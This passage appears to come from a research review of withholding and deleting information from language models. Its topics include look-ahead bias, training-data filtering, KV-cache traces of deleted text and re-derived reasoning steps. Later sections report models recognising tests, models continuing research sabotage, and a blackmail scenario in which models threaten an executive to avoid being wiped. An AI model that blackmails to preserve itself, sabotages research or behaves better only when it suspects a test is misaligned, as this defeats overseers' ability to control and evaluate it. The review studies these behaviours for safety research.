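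Each model saw 400 masked news summaries and, for each one, chose among four companies from the same sector and of similar size. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, but a model can do better by picking the company that is most often in the news, since the right answer always has news that day. With randomly chosen wrong answers, this strategy alone would have scored 36%. Dehkordi and colleagues therefore chose wrong answers with similar amounts of news, which lowered the strategy's score to 28%, and used 28% as the baseline.

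The commercial models picked the right company in 62% to 74% of cases. An open-weight model called Laya scored 32%, close enough to the baseline that it could be luck. Picking a company from four is much easier than naming it unprompted, so the commercial models would probably have identified fewer without the list. Still, their scores show that masking left plenty of information about the company in the input.

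A model can recognise a company without remembering what its shares did, and Dehkordi and colleagues give some reasons to doubt that memory drove the forecasts. The commercial models' readings of the news matched price moves before the market opened but not afterwards, and Laya showed the same pattern even though it barely recognised the companies. The commercial models' forecasts also got worse between the 2025 validation data and the 2026 test data, as other models' forecasts did. Putting the names back hardly changed the results of the model that recognised the most companies, but this is weak evidence because names add little information for a model that already recognises most of the companies.

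Dehkordi and colleagues can't rule out memorization, because all the decision models were released after the test period and their developers haven't disclosed the training data. The researchers have registered a further test that uses only news published after the models' release.

### Measuring the memory directly

*A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* gives a model a company's name and the date of the outcome, but no news, and scores how much the model appears to recall. If the model's forecasts depended only on its reading of the news, they should be no more accurate when this score is high.

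Forecasts were more accurate when the recall score was higher. According to a conference *Discussion* (2026) of the paper, the link between a model's reading of the news and the share's return was about 32% stronger when the score was one standard deviation higher. For forecasts of company investment based on earnings calls, the figure was about 12%. After the training cutoff, the recall score made no detectable difference, but the model's readings still predicted outcomes, so its apparent skill before the cutoff was probably a mixture of memory and real ability.

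A date alone can cause a model to forecast with hindsight. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) gave models identical economic statistics with either the real date or a false one. When the statistics came from 15 November 2008, every model's forecasts for every indicator were lower with the real date. When they came from 15 May 2021, every model forecast higher growth with the real date, because they associated the date with the recovery from the pandemic. DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations gave no sign of hindsight, even though its forecasts changed with the date.

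These gaps don't prove look-ahead bias, though. Forecasters in November 2008 knew they were in a financial crisis, so a model could have lowered its forecasts using only what people knew at the time. Deleting the date would remove this legitimate knowledge along with any hindsight.

### What masking destroys

In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that masking often removes information that a forecaster should have. For example, an announcement of 10,000 layoffs suggests deepening trouble at a struggling retailer, but may suggest careful cost control at a profitable technology company. After masking, both announcements become the same sentence about an unnamed firm laying off an unspecified number of employees.

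Wu and colleagues separated the loss of meaning from the loss of hindsight by using earnings calls from after GPT-4o-mini's training cutoff, so the model could not have learned the outcomes in training. For each call, the model estimated the risk that the company's credit rating would fall within a year. Its estimates from the original calls predicted downgrades better than its estimates from masked calls, whether the masking only replaced names and numbers or also paraphrased the text using Engelberg and colleagues' method. The masked estimates added no significant information when combined with the original ones.

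They describe the loss with a simple equation. Let R be the score from the original text and A the score from the masked text, both scaled to have the same average and spread. Then

A = ρR + u,

where ρ is the correlation between the scores and u is the distortion that masking introduces. If A contains no information about the outcome beyond what R provides, it explains only ρ² times as much of the variation in outcomes. With a correlation of 0.8, for example, masking would cost 36% of the explanatory power.

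Wu and colleagues also had the model rate ten credit-risk factors and quote a supporting passage for each. About 41% of the accuracy loss occurred because masking removed the evidence or led the model to cite a different passage. The other 59% occurred when the model cited the same passage but judged its risk differently. Leaving either the numbers or the names of companies and executives unmasked recovered more of the lost accuracy than leaving locations unmasked.

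These results make it harder to estimate look-ahead bias by comparing forecasts from original and masked texts. Engelberg and colleagues treat the difference as an upper limit on the bias. This limit can be far above the actual bias, because the difference includes the effect of lost meaning. It can also be too low, because a model that still recognises the company may use hindsight on both versions.

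Greve and Sablica (2025), in *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus*, try to preserve more of the text by swapping details between documents. After the names were removed from one AMD earnings call, many models could still identify the company from a "Financial Analyst Day" on May 6 in New York. Replacing the date and place with "late March" and "Texas" from another company's call would break up this combination. Such swaps made companies much harder for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify, but they also put some false details into each text.

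*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) instead adjusts how the model answers. Its method, FinCAD, finds a prompt that activates the model's memory of past outcomes, then uses that prompt to suppress the memory in the forecast. But if the forecasts then get worse, it is hard to tell whether FinCAD has suppressed only hindsight or also some real skill. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore recommend testing on events after the training cutoff, or using models whose training data end before the events.

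### Facts that no document states

Developers can also withhold a fact by deleting it from the training data. But a model may be able to infer the fact from hints in many documents, even if none of them states it.

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this by further training GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about a place called "City 50337". Each statement gave the distance or direction between City 50337 and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. One distance places City 50337 somewhere on a circle around the known city, a second narrows the location to at most two points, and a third usually shows which point is right. The researchers added some error to the distances, so the model had to combine more than three.

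When asked what City 50337 was, the trained model could answer "Paris", though none of the statements identified the city. Across five hidden cities, it gave the right name 56% of the time. It could also answer questions about the city's country and typical food. The statements weren't in the prompt, and the model didn't write out any reasoning. It had apparently made the connection during training, when treating City 50337 as another name for Paris would have helped it predict all the distances.

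Some other tasks required the model to combine even weaker hints. In one, the training documents gave the results of coin flips, and the model had to learn how often the coin landed heads. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models often gave the wrong probability, but models trained on the 80% coin consistently rated 80% as more likely than models trained on the 70% coin did. Treutlein and colleagues could use these ratings to tell which coin a GPT-3.5 model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases.

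GPT-3.5 did worse when the training examples were in its prompt instead, and essentially failed at the city and coin tasks. Checking whether a model can infer a fact from documents in its prompt may therefore underestimate what it could learn by training on them. However, the prompts contained at most 200 examples, and the model wasn't allowed to reason in writing.

The training data in these experiments made inference unusually easy because they contained thousands of statements about the same few cities. In ordinary training data, hints about a dangerous fact would be mixed with vast amounts of irrelevant text. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage the far more complex inferences this would require. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both, so later models may be better still at combining hints. *Out-of-Context Abduction*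 (2025) reports a related ability, in which models infer from their training examples what behaviour they are learning and can describe it when asked.

### Filtering a whole subject

Filtering can still work well if it removes enough of a subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents related to biological threats, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They first searched for documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The stricter filter deleted all of these, about 8% of the main training data. A gentler filter used a trained classifier in the last phase of training to keep documents that were probably harmless.

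O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons but is not itself dangerous. On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and used a version in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general knowledge seemed unaffected.

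The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. When developers instead train a finished model to refuse dangerous questions or suppress what it knows, others can usually undo this with a few hundred steps of further training.

This is consistent with the results of Treutlein and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues deleted documents by subject, including many that stated nothing dangerous, so they probably removed many of the hints as well. Their models were also small and much less capable than leading ones, which might infer more from what a filter leaves behind.

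The filtered models answered well when a question came with the summary of a paper containing the answer, so a search tool could undo much of the benefit of filtering. A further safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous text, stopped the models from using the summaries. But none of the defences worked when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further and also supplied text.

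O'Brien and colleagues trained models on incorrect biology documents in place of the deleted ones and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. The false documents often raised scores, perhaps because they taught the models enough of the vocabulary to guess better.

Filtering also seems less suited to general tendencies. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but that a model can learn a tendency such as rudeness from almost any part of the data.

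The same may be true of a practical skill like hacking. If a developer removed every description of a cyberattack from the training data, the model might still work out some attacks for itself. Hacking depends heavily on understanding how software works and where it can go wrong, and a model also learns this from ordinary programming and debugging.

### Working out that a situation is a test

Evaluators often avoid telling a model that it is being tested, because they want to know how it would behave in real use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use and adapt its behaviour accordingly. A model could tell them apart without changing its behaviour, so evaluators need evidence of both abilities.

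Apollo Research reports that models' awareness of being tested increasingly affects tests for behaviour such as deception. Frequent suspicion doesn't by itself mean that a model is good at recognising tests, though. An evaluator also needs to know how often the model suspects a test during real tasks. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of tests. If it also does so in 90% of real tasks, its suspicion provides no information about which is which. If it does so in 45% of real tasks, its suspicion doubles the odds that a task is a test.

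Ordinary features of an invented situation can suggest to a model that it is being tested. A fictional company may have no history beyond a few files, all about the same dilemma. The model may face a decision with serious consequences within minutes of starting work. It may also have seen similar test questions in its training data. Real tasks can have any of these features, but a test is more likely when several appear together.

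Suppose one task in 100 is a test, and a particular task has five such features, each three times as likely in a test as in real work. If the features are independent within each setting, together they multiply the odds of a test by 3⁵ = 243 and raise its probability from 1% to 71%. If an evaluator removes one of them, the probability is still 45%. Removing the most obvious clue may therefore not be enough, as with weak proxies for sex or race.

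If models behave differently when they suspect a test, the results may not apply to real use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lists growing evaluation awareness as a concern in its work on research sabotage. It found no model that sabotaged research unprompted. In tests of whether models would continue sabotage already under way, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 3%, and Claude Opus 4.7 never. These rates would understate sabotage in real use if the models behaved better because they suspected a test, but they could overstate it if the models treated the scenario as fiction.

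### When withholding works

A fact is easiest to withhold when it is new, local and unpredictable, and the model's tools can't find it. A model can't have memorised an event that happened after its training cutoff, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o recalled no economic data from after its cutoff. But an agent with web search can look up a recent event, just as other agents found the names of anonymous interviewees.

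Keeping a fact local means that no other document states it or hints at it. For example, a manager might record the most a company will pay for a used van in a file that the company's negotiating agent can't open. If the agent has already read the file, deleting its text from the conversation may not remove the information, because the model's stored state can still contain it.

Even if the agent has never seen the note, it can estimate the limit from the rough price of used vans, so the manager has withheld the exact figure but not the likely range. If the note instead contains a random code, the agent can only guess, as with the digits of a deleted phone number.

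Randomness can also hide which tasks are tests. An evaluator could let a model do ordinary work and then choose at random which finished tasks to examine. The model may know that the evaluator examines one task in 100, but nothing in a task can raise or lower that probability, because the evaluator hasn't chosen yet. This meets the definition of removal exactly, but it only works for situations that come up in ordinary work. To find out how a model would handle a rare emergency, the evaluator usually has to stage one, and the model may be able to tell that it is staged.

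## Deleted text that survives in a model's stored state

Suppose the manager's price limit does end up in the negotiating agent's conversation, which now reads: "The most we can pay for the van is £8,400. The seller's name is Dana. Please reply by Friday." The manager notices the mistake and deletes the first sentence. The other two sentences give no clue to the limit, but the model may still have information about the limit because it has stored numbers for "Dana" and "Friday" that it computed when the first sentence was still in its input.

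### What a transformer stores

In each layer of a transformer, every attention head updates the tokens' lists of numbers as follows:

1. The model computes three shorter lists from each token's current numbers, called the query, the key and the value.
2. It compares the token's query with its own key and with the key of every earlier token, which gives a score for each.
3. It converts the scores into weights that sum to one, then takes the weighted average of the values.
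4. It adds a transformed version of this average to the token's numbers, which go on to the next layer after some further processing.

For token i, the average in step 3 is

Σ w_ij v_j, summed over all j ≤ i,

where v_j is the value of token j and w_ij is the weight that token i gives it. If "Friday" gives "8,400" a weight of 0.3, then three tenths of the value for "8,400" goes into the average for "Friday". In the next layer, the model computes the key and value for "Friday" from numbers that already include this contribution. Only the first layer's keys and values depend on a single token and its position. In every later layer, they can depend on all the text before it.

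Each new token needs the keys and values of the earlier tokens. These never change, because a token draws only on what came before it, so the model stores them in the KV cache instead of computing them again. This means the entries for "Dana" and "Friday" were computed while the price limit was still in the conversation.

A developer who wants to delete a passage from the cache has three main options.

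| Operation | Entries for the passage | Entries for later text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiding (masking) | Stored, but no longer readable | Unchanged |
| Evicting | Discarded | Unchanged |
| Recomputing | Absent | Computed again without the passage |

Hiding a passage sets its attention scores to minus infinity, so its attention weights become zero. Evicting the passage deletes its stored entries, which also frees memory. Neither method changes the information that later entries already contain from the passage. Recomputing those later entries without the passage removes that information, and the model can safely reuse the entries from before the passage.

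Sometimes the absorbed information reappears word for word. In *KV-Repurpose*, Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026) gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, a prompt that stated the user's name and then presented a document. They stored only the document's entries and reused them in a new prompt that asked for the name but didn't contain it. The model gave the right surname at least once in three attempts for 35 of 100 common surnames. It never gave the right surname when they built the document's entries without a name in front.

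Both prompts drew attention to the name, so leaks would probably be rarer in ordinary use. But a service that reuses one customer's document cache for another could leak details from the first customer's messages. Ikeda and colleagues therefore build their document caches in a separate request that contains no user text.

### Information missing from the summaries

Some systems routinely evict text from the cache to save memory. Models that reason at length can write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer, and the cache grows with each one. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in blocks and write a short summary after each block. The software then evicts the block's cache entries and keeps those of the summary. In the training data, blocks averaged about 1,150 tokens and summaries 194. Evicting the blocks' entries cut the cache's peak size by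 a factor of two to three for most of the models.

The model computes a summary's cache entries while it can still read the block, so the entries may contain information from the block that the summary's text leaves out. To test this, Kontonis and colleagues ran one of their models, based on Qwen3-8B, on the 30 problems of a 2024 US mathematics contest. Accuracy was 66.1% when the software kept the original entries. It fell to 50.8% when the software discarded the cache after each summary and recomputed it from the problem and the summaries alone, which changed the stored numbers but not the summaries' text.

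The first figure comes from 64 attempts per problem and the second from only eight, but a 15-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Lost information may not explain the whole gap, because the recomputed entries also differed from those used in training, which were all computed in the normal way.

In a second experiment, Kontonis and colleagues looked for a specific piece of evicted text. They inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block of each of 15,000 reasoning transcripts. The transcripts' summaries were unrelated to the passcodes. They then trained a probe to predict the digits from the stored entries of a single summary. None of the passcodes in the test set appeared in the training set, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising them. Random guessing would get 10% of the digits right.

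| Summary | Access to the passcode | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | None, since it came before the passcode | 10% | 10% |
| Second | Direct | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Third | None, since the block was gone | 26.7% | 23.0% |

The first summary was a control. Information in a transformer moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so entries computed before the passcode can't contain it. If the probe had scored above 10% there, the result would have had to come from a flaw in the experiment, such as a pattern in the digits.

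The second block's entries were no longer available when the model reached the third summary, so any trace of the passcode must have come through the second summary's entries. That route takes several steps, which fits with the trace being stronger in later layers. In Qwen3-8B, the probe got 10.8% of digits right from the fourth layer and 26.5% from the last. In a small model that Kontonis and colleagues trained on artificial data, a trace persisted up to seven blocks later and did not fade as the model improved at its task.

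With 26.7% accuracy per digit, the probe would rarely recover a whole passcode. If it were equally accurate on every digit and its errors were independent, it would get all five right about once in 740 attempts, compared with once in 100,000 by guessing. Preserving the passcode also would not have helped the model with the mathematics. The fall in contest accuracy is better evidence that models use the information left in the entries.

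### Masking and recomputation compared

*Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) compared masking with recomputation on 600 cases in which a later record replaces an earlier one. In one case, the text states that Mike Mignola created the comic-book character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, and that Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. An update then names Stanton as the character's creator, which changes the answer to "Who employs the creator of Abe Sapien?" from Dark Horse Comics to Pixar.

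The researchers removed the outdated record, which in this example named Mignola as the creator, either by masking it or by deleting its text and recomputing the cache. The name "Dark Horse Comics" usually stayed in the text, but the link from the character to that company was gone. They then asked the model about both the past and the present.

| Model | Questions about | Full access | Masked | Recomputed |
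| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | Past | 88.2% | 74.0% | 33.5% |
| | Present | 81.2% | 84.2% | 88.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Past | 85.8% | 80.2% | 60.0% |
| | Present | 44.2% | 63.9% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Past | 97.0% | 82.3% | 41.3% |
| | Present | 81.8% | 83.2% | 92.8% |

After masking, Qwen3-32B still answered 82.3% of the questions about the deleted past. After recomputation, it answered 41.3%, although the readable text was the same. It could have answered these without any leak from recomputation. In 520 of the 600 cases, the old answer still appeared somewhere in the text, so a model could sometimes pick it out. The model may also have learned some answers in training; for example, Mignola really did create Abe Sapien. But training can't explain the gap between masking and recomputation, because the gap persisted on questions that the models got wrong without any text.

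Deleting text also moves later tokens up to fill the space, which changes their keys and might have explained the gap. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested the effects of content and position separately. In one test, they rebuilt the later entries without the deleted record but kept every token at its original position. In the other, they kept the content of the later entries but moved them up. With Qwen3-32B, rebuilding lowered accuracy on the past from 82.3% to 44.8%, while moving left it at 82.2%. The other two models showed the same pattern, so the information was in the content of the entries.

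Traces of an outdated record let the models answer questions about the past. They probably also interfered with the new record, since recomputation improved answers about the present by 4 to 10 points over masking.

A simpler task shows how a trace can preserve a detail the model still needs. For example, an early record might give a duration as 12 hours, and a later one might change the number to 18, with an instruction to use the earlier unit. With access to both records, Qwen3-32B nearly always gave the complete answer, "18 hours". When Zhou and colleagues masked the whole early record, the model gave complete answers in 36 of 60 such cases. It did so in only three when they deleted the record and recomputed the stored state. When they masked only the old number, it answered all 60 correctly.

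Masking can be even less effective in models that combine attention with other kinds of layer. Zhou and colleagues could mask only the attention layers in Qwen3.8-27B. The other layers keep a running state that already held information from the passage, and the masks did not change that state.

### When old entries drop out automatically

Some models keep only a fixed number of recent entries in some or all of their layers. When a new token arrives, the software evicts the oldest. This is called a sliding window, and it limits the memory a model needs, but it does not guarantee that the model forgets old text.

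In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) tested whether deleted text survives in a model's stored state, using a secret code followed by filler text. They limited five models to a window of 512 tokens and had each model choose among four possible codes, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Once the code's own entry was no longer readable, accuracy was 32% and 47% for two small Qwen models, 82% for Llama 3.1 8B, 97% for Mistral 7B and 100% for Meta's Muse Glimmer. When they recomputed the stored state for the last 512 tokens from text that no longer included the code, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing.

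How long the information lasted depended heavily on the model. In a harder test, the prompt announced a marker, and the code appeared later, right after that marker. When the question came, the code was 32 to 256 tokens outside the window. With fewer than 512 filler tokens between the announcement and the code, Glimmer chose correctly 95% of the time and Mistral 54%. With longer gaps, these figures fell to 63% and 40%, and the other models did little better than guessing. Glimmer and Mistral were both designed with sliding windows and may have learned to pass information along as a result, but they also differ from the other models in many other ways.

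The window does set an outer limit. In one layer, attention can carry information forward by at most W − 1 positions, where W is the size of the window. Each further layer can add the same distance, so after L layers the furthest the information can have travelled is

L(W − 1).

With 32 layers, as in Mistral 7B, and a window of 512 tokens, this comes to 16,352 tokens. Beyond that distance, a deleted passage can't affect the model's output through the cache. It could still affect the output through text, for example if the model repeated the code in a reply that is still within that distance. Below the limit, information could survive but doesn't have to, and the small Qwen models lost most of it within a few tokens.

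### Repairing the cache without recomputing it

Recomputing the stored state can take a lot of computation, and the amount depends mainly on how much text follows the deletion. Suppose someone deletes a 100-token passage that starts after the first 1,000 tokens of a 32,000-token conversation. Processing the passage took about 105,000 query-key comparisons in each attention head. Recomputing the 30,900 tokens after it takes about 508 million, almost 5,000 times as many.

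*KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a substitute that takes less computation. It replaces the passage's entries with an equal number of new ones and leaves the rest of the cache unchanged. A small add-on, with about 0.6% as many trainable parameters as the model itself, generates the replacements. The researchers trained it so that the model's answers from the patched cache would match its answers from a prompt that had never contained the passage. Later tokens attend to the replacement entries, which can counteract the passage's influence still present in the other entries.

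In one test, a long text gave two different numbers for the same key, and the model had to report the second after the researchers erased the first. It did this almost perfectly for texts of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, whether the researchers patched the cache or recomputed it. Patching took 30% longer at 32,000 tokens than at 1,000, while recomputing took 17.6 times as long.

Li and colleagues also erased misleading passages from documents, and malicious file instructions that told the model to choose the wrong tool. In these tests, the patch was less accurate than recomputation but 2.9 to 10.7 times as fast. It did better than every other shortcut they tried, including evicting the passage, recomputing only 15% of the later entries and telling the model to ignore the passage. Telling the model to ignore the passage leaves the cache unchanged, so the model can still read the information and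 it can still affect the output.

The patch changes how the model uses the information but doesn't remove it, because the later entries still reflect the erased passage. Li and colleagues tested only the model's answers, so a probe trained on the later entries or an unusual question might still recover the passage. Such recovery would matter little for stopping a malicious instruction from working but a lot for destroying a secret. Using the patch also requires knowing exactly which passage to erase, and Li and colleagues tested it on only one continuous passage at a time.

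### Encoding each block separately

Deletion would be simple if the stored entries for one passage never depended on another passage. *Memory as a Cache* (Wang and Liu, 2026) describes SMem, a model with this property. SMem divides text into blocks of 64 tokens, and an encoder converts each block to stored vectors without access to any other block. A second component, the reader, combines information from different blocks to make predictions but never alters the stored vectors.

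Deleting a block's vectors leaves the memory exactly as it would have been if the model had never encoded the block. This follows from how the model's parts are connected, so it holds whatever the model has learned. After the deletion, the model only has to reprocess the current block before it continues.

Wang and Liu checked this by planting a key and a value in one block and later asking for the value. The models retrieved it in 3% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the distance. After they deleted the block, the rate was at most 0.3%, the same as if they had never planted anything. Deleting a neighbouring block changed the retrieval rate by less than four percentage points. Deleting a block and then generating text was 8.5 to 452 times as fast as recomputing an ordinary transformer's cache, although the texts in this comparison were at least 32 times as long as those the models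 had trained on.

Developers must choose this design before training begins, and training took 15% to 24% longer per processor. SMem's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was between 4.7% lower and 2.8% higher than that of a matched transformer with learned position codes, an older technique. It was 7.4% to 8.5% higher than that of a transformer with rotary position codes, which Qwen3 and many other current models use. Adding rotary codes to SMem closed between 29% and 59% of this gap. The largest model trained had only 1.4 billion parameters, so it is unclear how the design would compare at the size of leading models.

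Much of the difficulty comes from encoding a block without access to the text before it. Wang and Liu trained pairs of models that were identical except that one couldn't use information from other blocks and had no reader to compensate. The restricted model needed 0.23 more bits per token on average, but 1.9 more for uncommon tokens that had already appeared in an earlier block.

Encoding documents separately causes the same problem in a model that wasn't designed for it. In tests with GPT-OSS-120B, Ikeda and colleagues found no loss on questions about a single document. On three sets of questions that required combining documents, scores fell from 0.71 to 0.60, from 0.80 to 0.50, and from 0.61 to 0.40, where 1 is perfect. The links between passages that make a cache hard to clean also help the model reason across those passages.

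### What recomputation guarantees

Chlon and Huang, whose work on the value of deleted context appeared in the first section, also prove what recomputation achieves. Let G be the deleted text, R the text that remains and Z the state that the model builds from R. If the new run reuses nothing computed from G, and any random choices it makes are independent of G, then

I(G; Z | R) = 0.

The recomputed state contains no information about the deleted text beyond what the remaining text provides. If two conversations differ only in the deleted passage, recomputation gives them the same state, or the same probabilities over states if the process is random. The same is then true of the model's answers. Masking and eviction don't guarantee this, because they keep entries that the model computed from the deleted text.

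The guarantee covers only the stored state, and the remaining text may still depend on what was deleted. In the contest experiment, the cache was recomputed without the deleted reasoning, but the summaries still stated its conclusions. A model's earlier replies can also repeat deleted facts. Zhou and colleagues tested histories in which a later note repeated information from an outdated record. Llama-3.1-70B gave the current answer in 46 of 50 cases with only the record masked, and in all 50 with the note masked too.

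Recomputation also fails to remove deleted content if the model can infer it from the remaining text. In the van example, recomputation is enough if only the seller's name and the deadline remain in the conversation. But if the remark "Dana wants £9,500, which is £1,100 over our limit" also remains, the model can recover the £8,400 limit by subtraction.

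## Reasoning steps that a model derives again after deletion

Working out the £8,400 limit by subtraction is an example of re-derivation, in which a model produces deleted content again by reasoning from the text that remains. Re-derivation doesn't require any stored trace of the deleted text, so it can happen even after recomputation.

For example, a school buys 17 boxes of 24 pencils and gives out 150, and a model has to say how many are left. Its working has three steps:

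1. There are 17 boxes of 24 pencils.
2. 17 × 24 = 408.
3. 408 − 150 = 258.

If someone deletes step 2 and recomputes the cache before the model writes step 3, the model can multiply again and still reach 258. To prevent this, they would also have to delete one of the two numbers from both step 1 and the question.

### Deleting sentences to see which ones matter

Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and they read it to learn why a model gave an answer or took an action. But a sentence in the chain of thought may not have influenced the outcome. An obvious test is to delete the sentence and see whether the outcome changes.

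Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. If the answer had stopped changing, they took the rest of the reasoning to be post hoc, meaning that the model wrote it after the conclusion was settled. But on one of the science sets, the model scored 96% both with and without written reasoning, and a model that can answer without its reasoning may still use it when it is there.

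In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) later deleted single steps from the middle of four reasoning models' correct solutions to two sets of maths problems. Deleting a step changed the answer for only 205 (1.8%) of the 11,549 steps they tested. The highest share for any model on either set was 8.9%.

The other 98% of steps may still have helped produce the answer, because a model can recover what a deleted step contained from the steps that remain. If all three steps of the pencil problem are on the page, deleting step 2 leaves the answer in step 3, and deleting step 3 leaves the 408 in step 2. Neither deletion matters much alone, but a model that loses both steps has to redo the whole calculation. The solutions in the study had the same kind of overlap. With QwQ-32B, one of the four models, the last 5% of a solution was always enough to recover the answer, so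 deleting an earlier step could hardly make a difference. Zhai and colleagues distinguish whether a model still needs a step from whether writing it was useful in the first place.

If a model gives the same answer after a reasoning step is deleted, at least three explanations are possible. The model may not have used the step, the same content may appear elsewhere in the input, or the model may have derived the deleted content again. Researchers who switch off components of a network face a similar ambiguity.

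Deleting many steps together can reduce the ambiguity. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, also found that deleting a single step, even an important one, rarely mattered. They then took maths problems that models usually got wrong without written reasoning. They deleted any step in each solution that gave away the answer by itself, along with everything after the point where the model could already answer. They kept deleting steps one at a time, restoring a step if the model gave fewer than four correct answers in five attempts without it or if its removal made the remaining text too improbable.

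With the best method tested, an average of 18% to 31% of the steps remained, depending on the model and the problems. So the models could do without most of the steps at once, but not all of them. They may still have used some of the deleted steps originally. If two steps state the same value, the procedure deletes the one it tries deleting first and keeps the other, regardless of which one the model used.

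Useful content also seems to be spread throughout the chain of thought. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (Wang and Wei, 2026), one model answered 49.9% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly without reasoning and 84.2% with a chain of thought in its prompt. Shuffling the sentences lowered accuracy to 83.5%, and shuffling every word lowered it to 69.6%. In other tests, deleting explicit statements of the answer made little difference, and cutting more text from the end reduced accuracy gradually. If the useful content had been concentrated in a final conclusion, accuracy would have dropped sharply once that was cut.

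### Keeping a deleted idea from coming back

Most of these tests make the model answer immediately. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Thought Anchors* that this can hide the importance of early steps. Suppose a plan at the start of a solution leads the model to do a crucial calculation near the end. If the researchers force an answer before that calculation, the answer will be wrong with or without the plan, so the plan will appear not to matter.

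They instead deleted a sentence and everything after it, then let the model continue to a final answer 100 times. They compared these answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence. The model often wrote nearly the same sentence again, so they counted only continuations in which the replacement had a clearly different meaning. On difficult maths problems, forced answers had made calculations look most important, but the new method gave more weight to plans and to sentences in which the model expressed doubt or went back over its work.

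But an idea that is missing from the replacement sentence can still return later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measure how persistently this happens with a resilience score:

1. Choose a target sentence and set its score to zero.
2. Delete the sentence and everything after it, and let the model write a new continuation.
3. Find the sentence in the continuation that is closest in meaning to the target.
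4. If the two are similar enough, add one to the score, move to the new sentence and repeat from step 2.
5. Stop when no sentence is similar enough, or after a fixed number of rounds.

If an idea comes back twice and then disappears, for instance, its score is 2.

They applied this to a fictional scenario in which a model plays Alex, an AI assistant that handles a company's email. Alex learns from the emails that an executive named Kyle will wipe it at 5 pm and is having an affair. For each of four open-weight reasoning models, they collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations from every sentence.

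Self-preservation statements, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove. They disappeared after about one to four rounds in all four models, while important planning statements were harder to remove.

When a model derives a deleted step again, the step can look much less important than it is. Suppose a model blackmails Kyle in 90% of continuations that contain a certain plan, but in only 10% of those that don't. If the plan comes back in 80% of continuations after its deletion, the overall blackmail rate falls only to 74%.

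Macar and colleagues therefore compared two measures. Let S be the deleted sentence at position i, let Tᵢ, Tᵢ₊₁ and so on be the new sentences from that position onwards, and let ≉ mean "differs in meaning from". D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. Then

basic importance = D[P(outcome | Tᵢ ≉ S) ‖ P(outcome | S)]

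strict importance = D[P(outcome | Tⱼ ≉ S for every j ≥ i) ‖ P(outcome | S)].

The basic measure only requires the first new sentence to differ from S, while the strict one requires the idea in S to be absent from the whole continuation. All kinds of sentence looked about equally important on the basic measure, but on the strict one plans looked more important than the rest, and statements of self-preservation scored only about 0.001 to 0.003.

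The strict measure may exaggerate the importance of plans because it selects continuations in which the idea happened not to return. A model that has turned away from blackmail for some other reason is unlikely to write a plan for it. The low score for self-preservation is also inconclusive, as Macar and colleagues acknowledge. The emails about the wipe are still in the prompt, so a model could act to save itself without writing that this is its goal.

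Another of their experiments shows that deleting a piece of information doesn't undo the reasoning it has already shaped. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. For each of 40 questions, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish.

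The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, so no single sentence was responsible. Deleting only the hint and recomputing the cache would leave this bias in place, because it is in the wording of the reasoning.

### Agents that lose their earlier reasoning

An agent that uses tools over several turns normally writes some reasoning in each turn and can read it in later ones. But services that pass a conversation from one AI provider to another often delete the earlier reasoning, because providers have different rules about keeping it. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measures how this deletion affects an agent's work.

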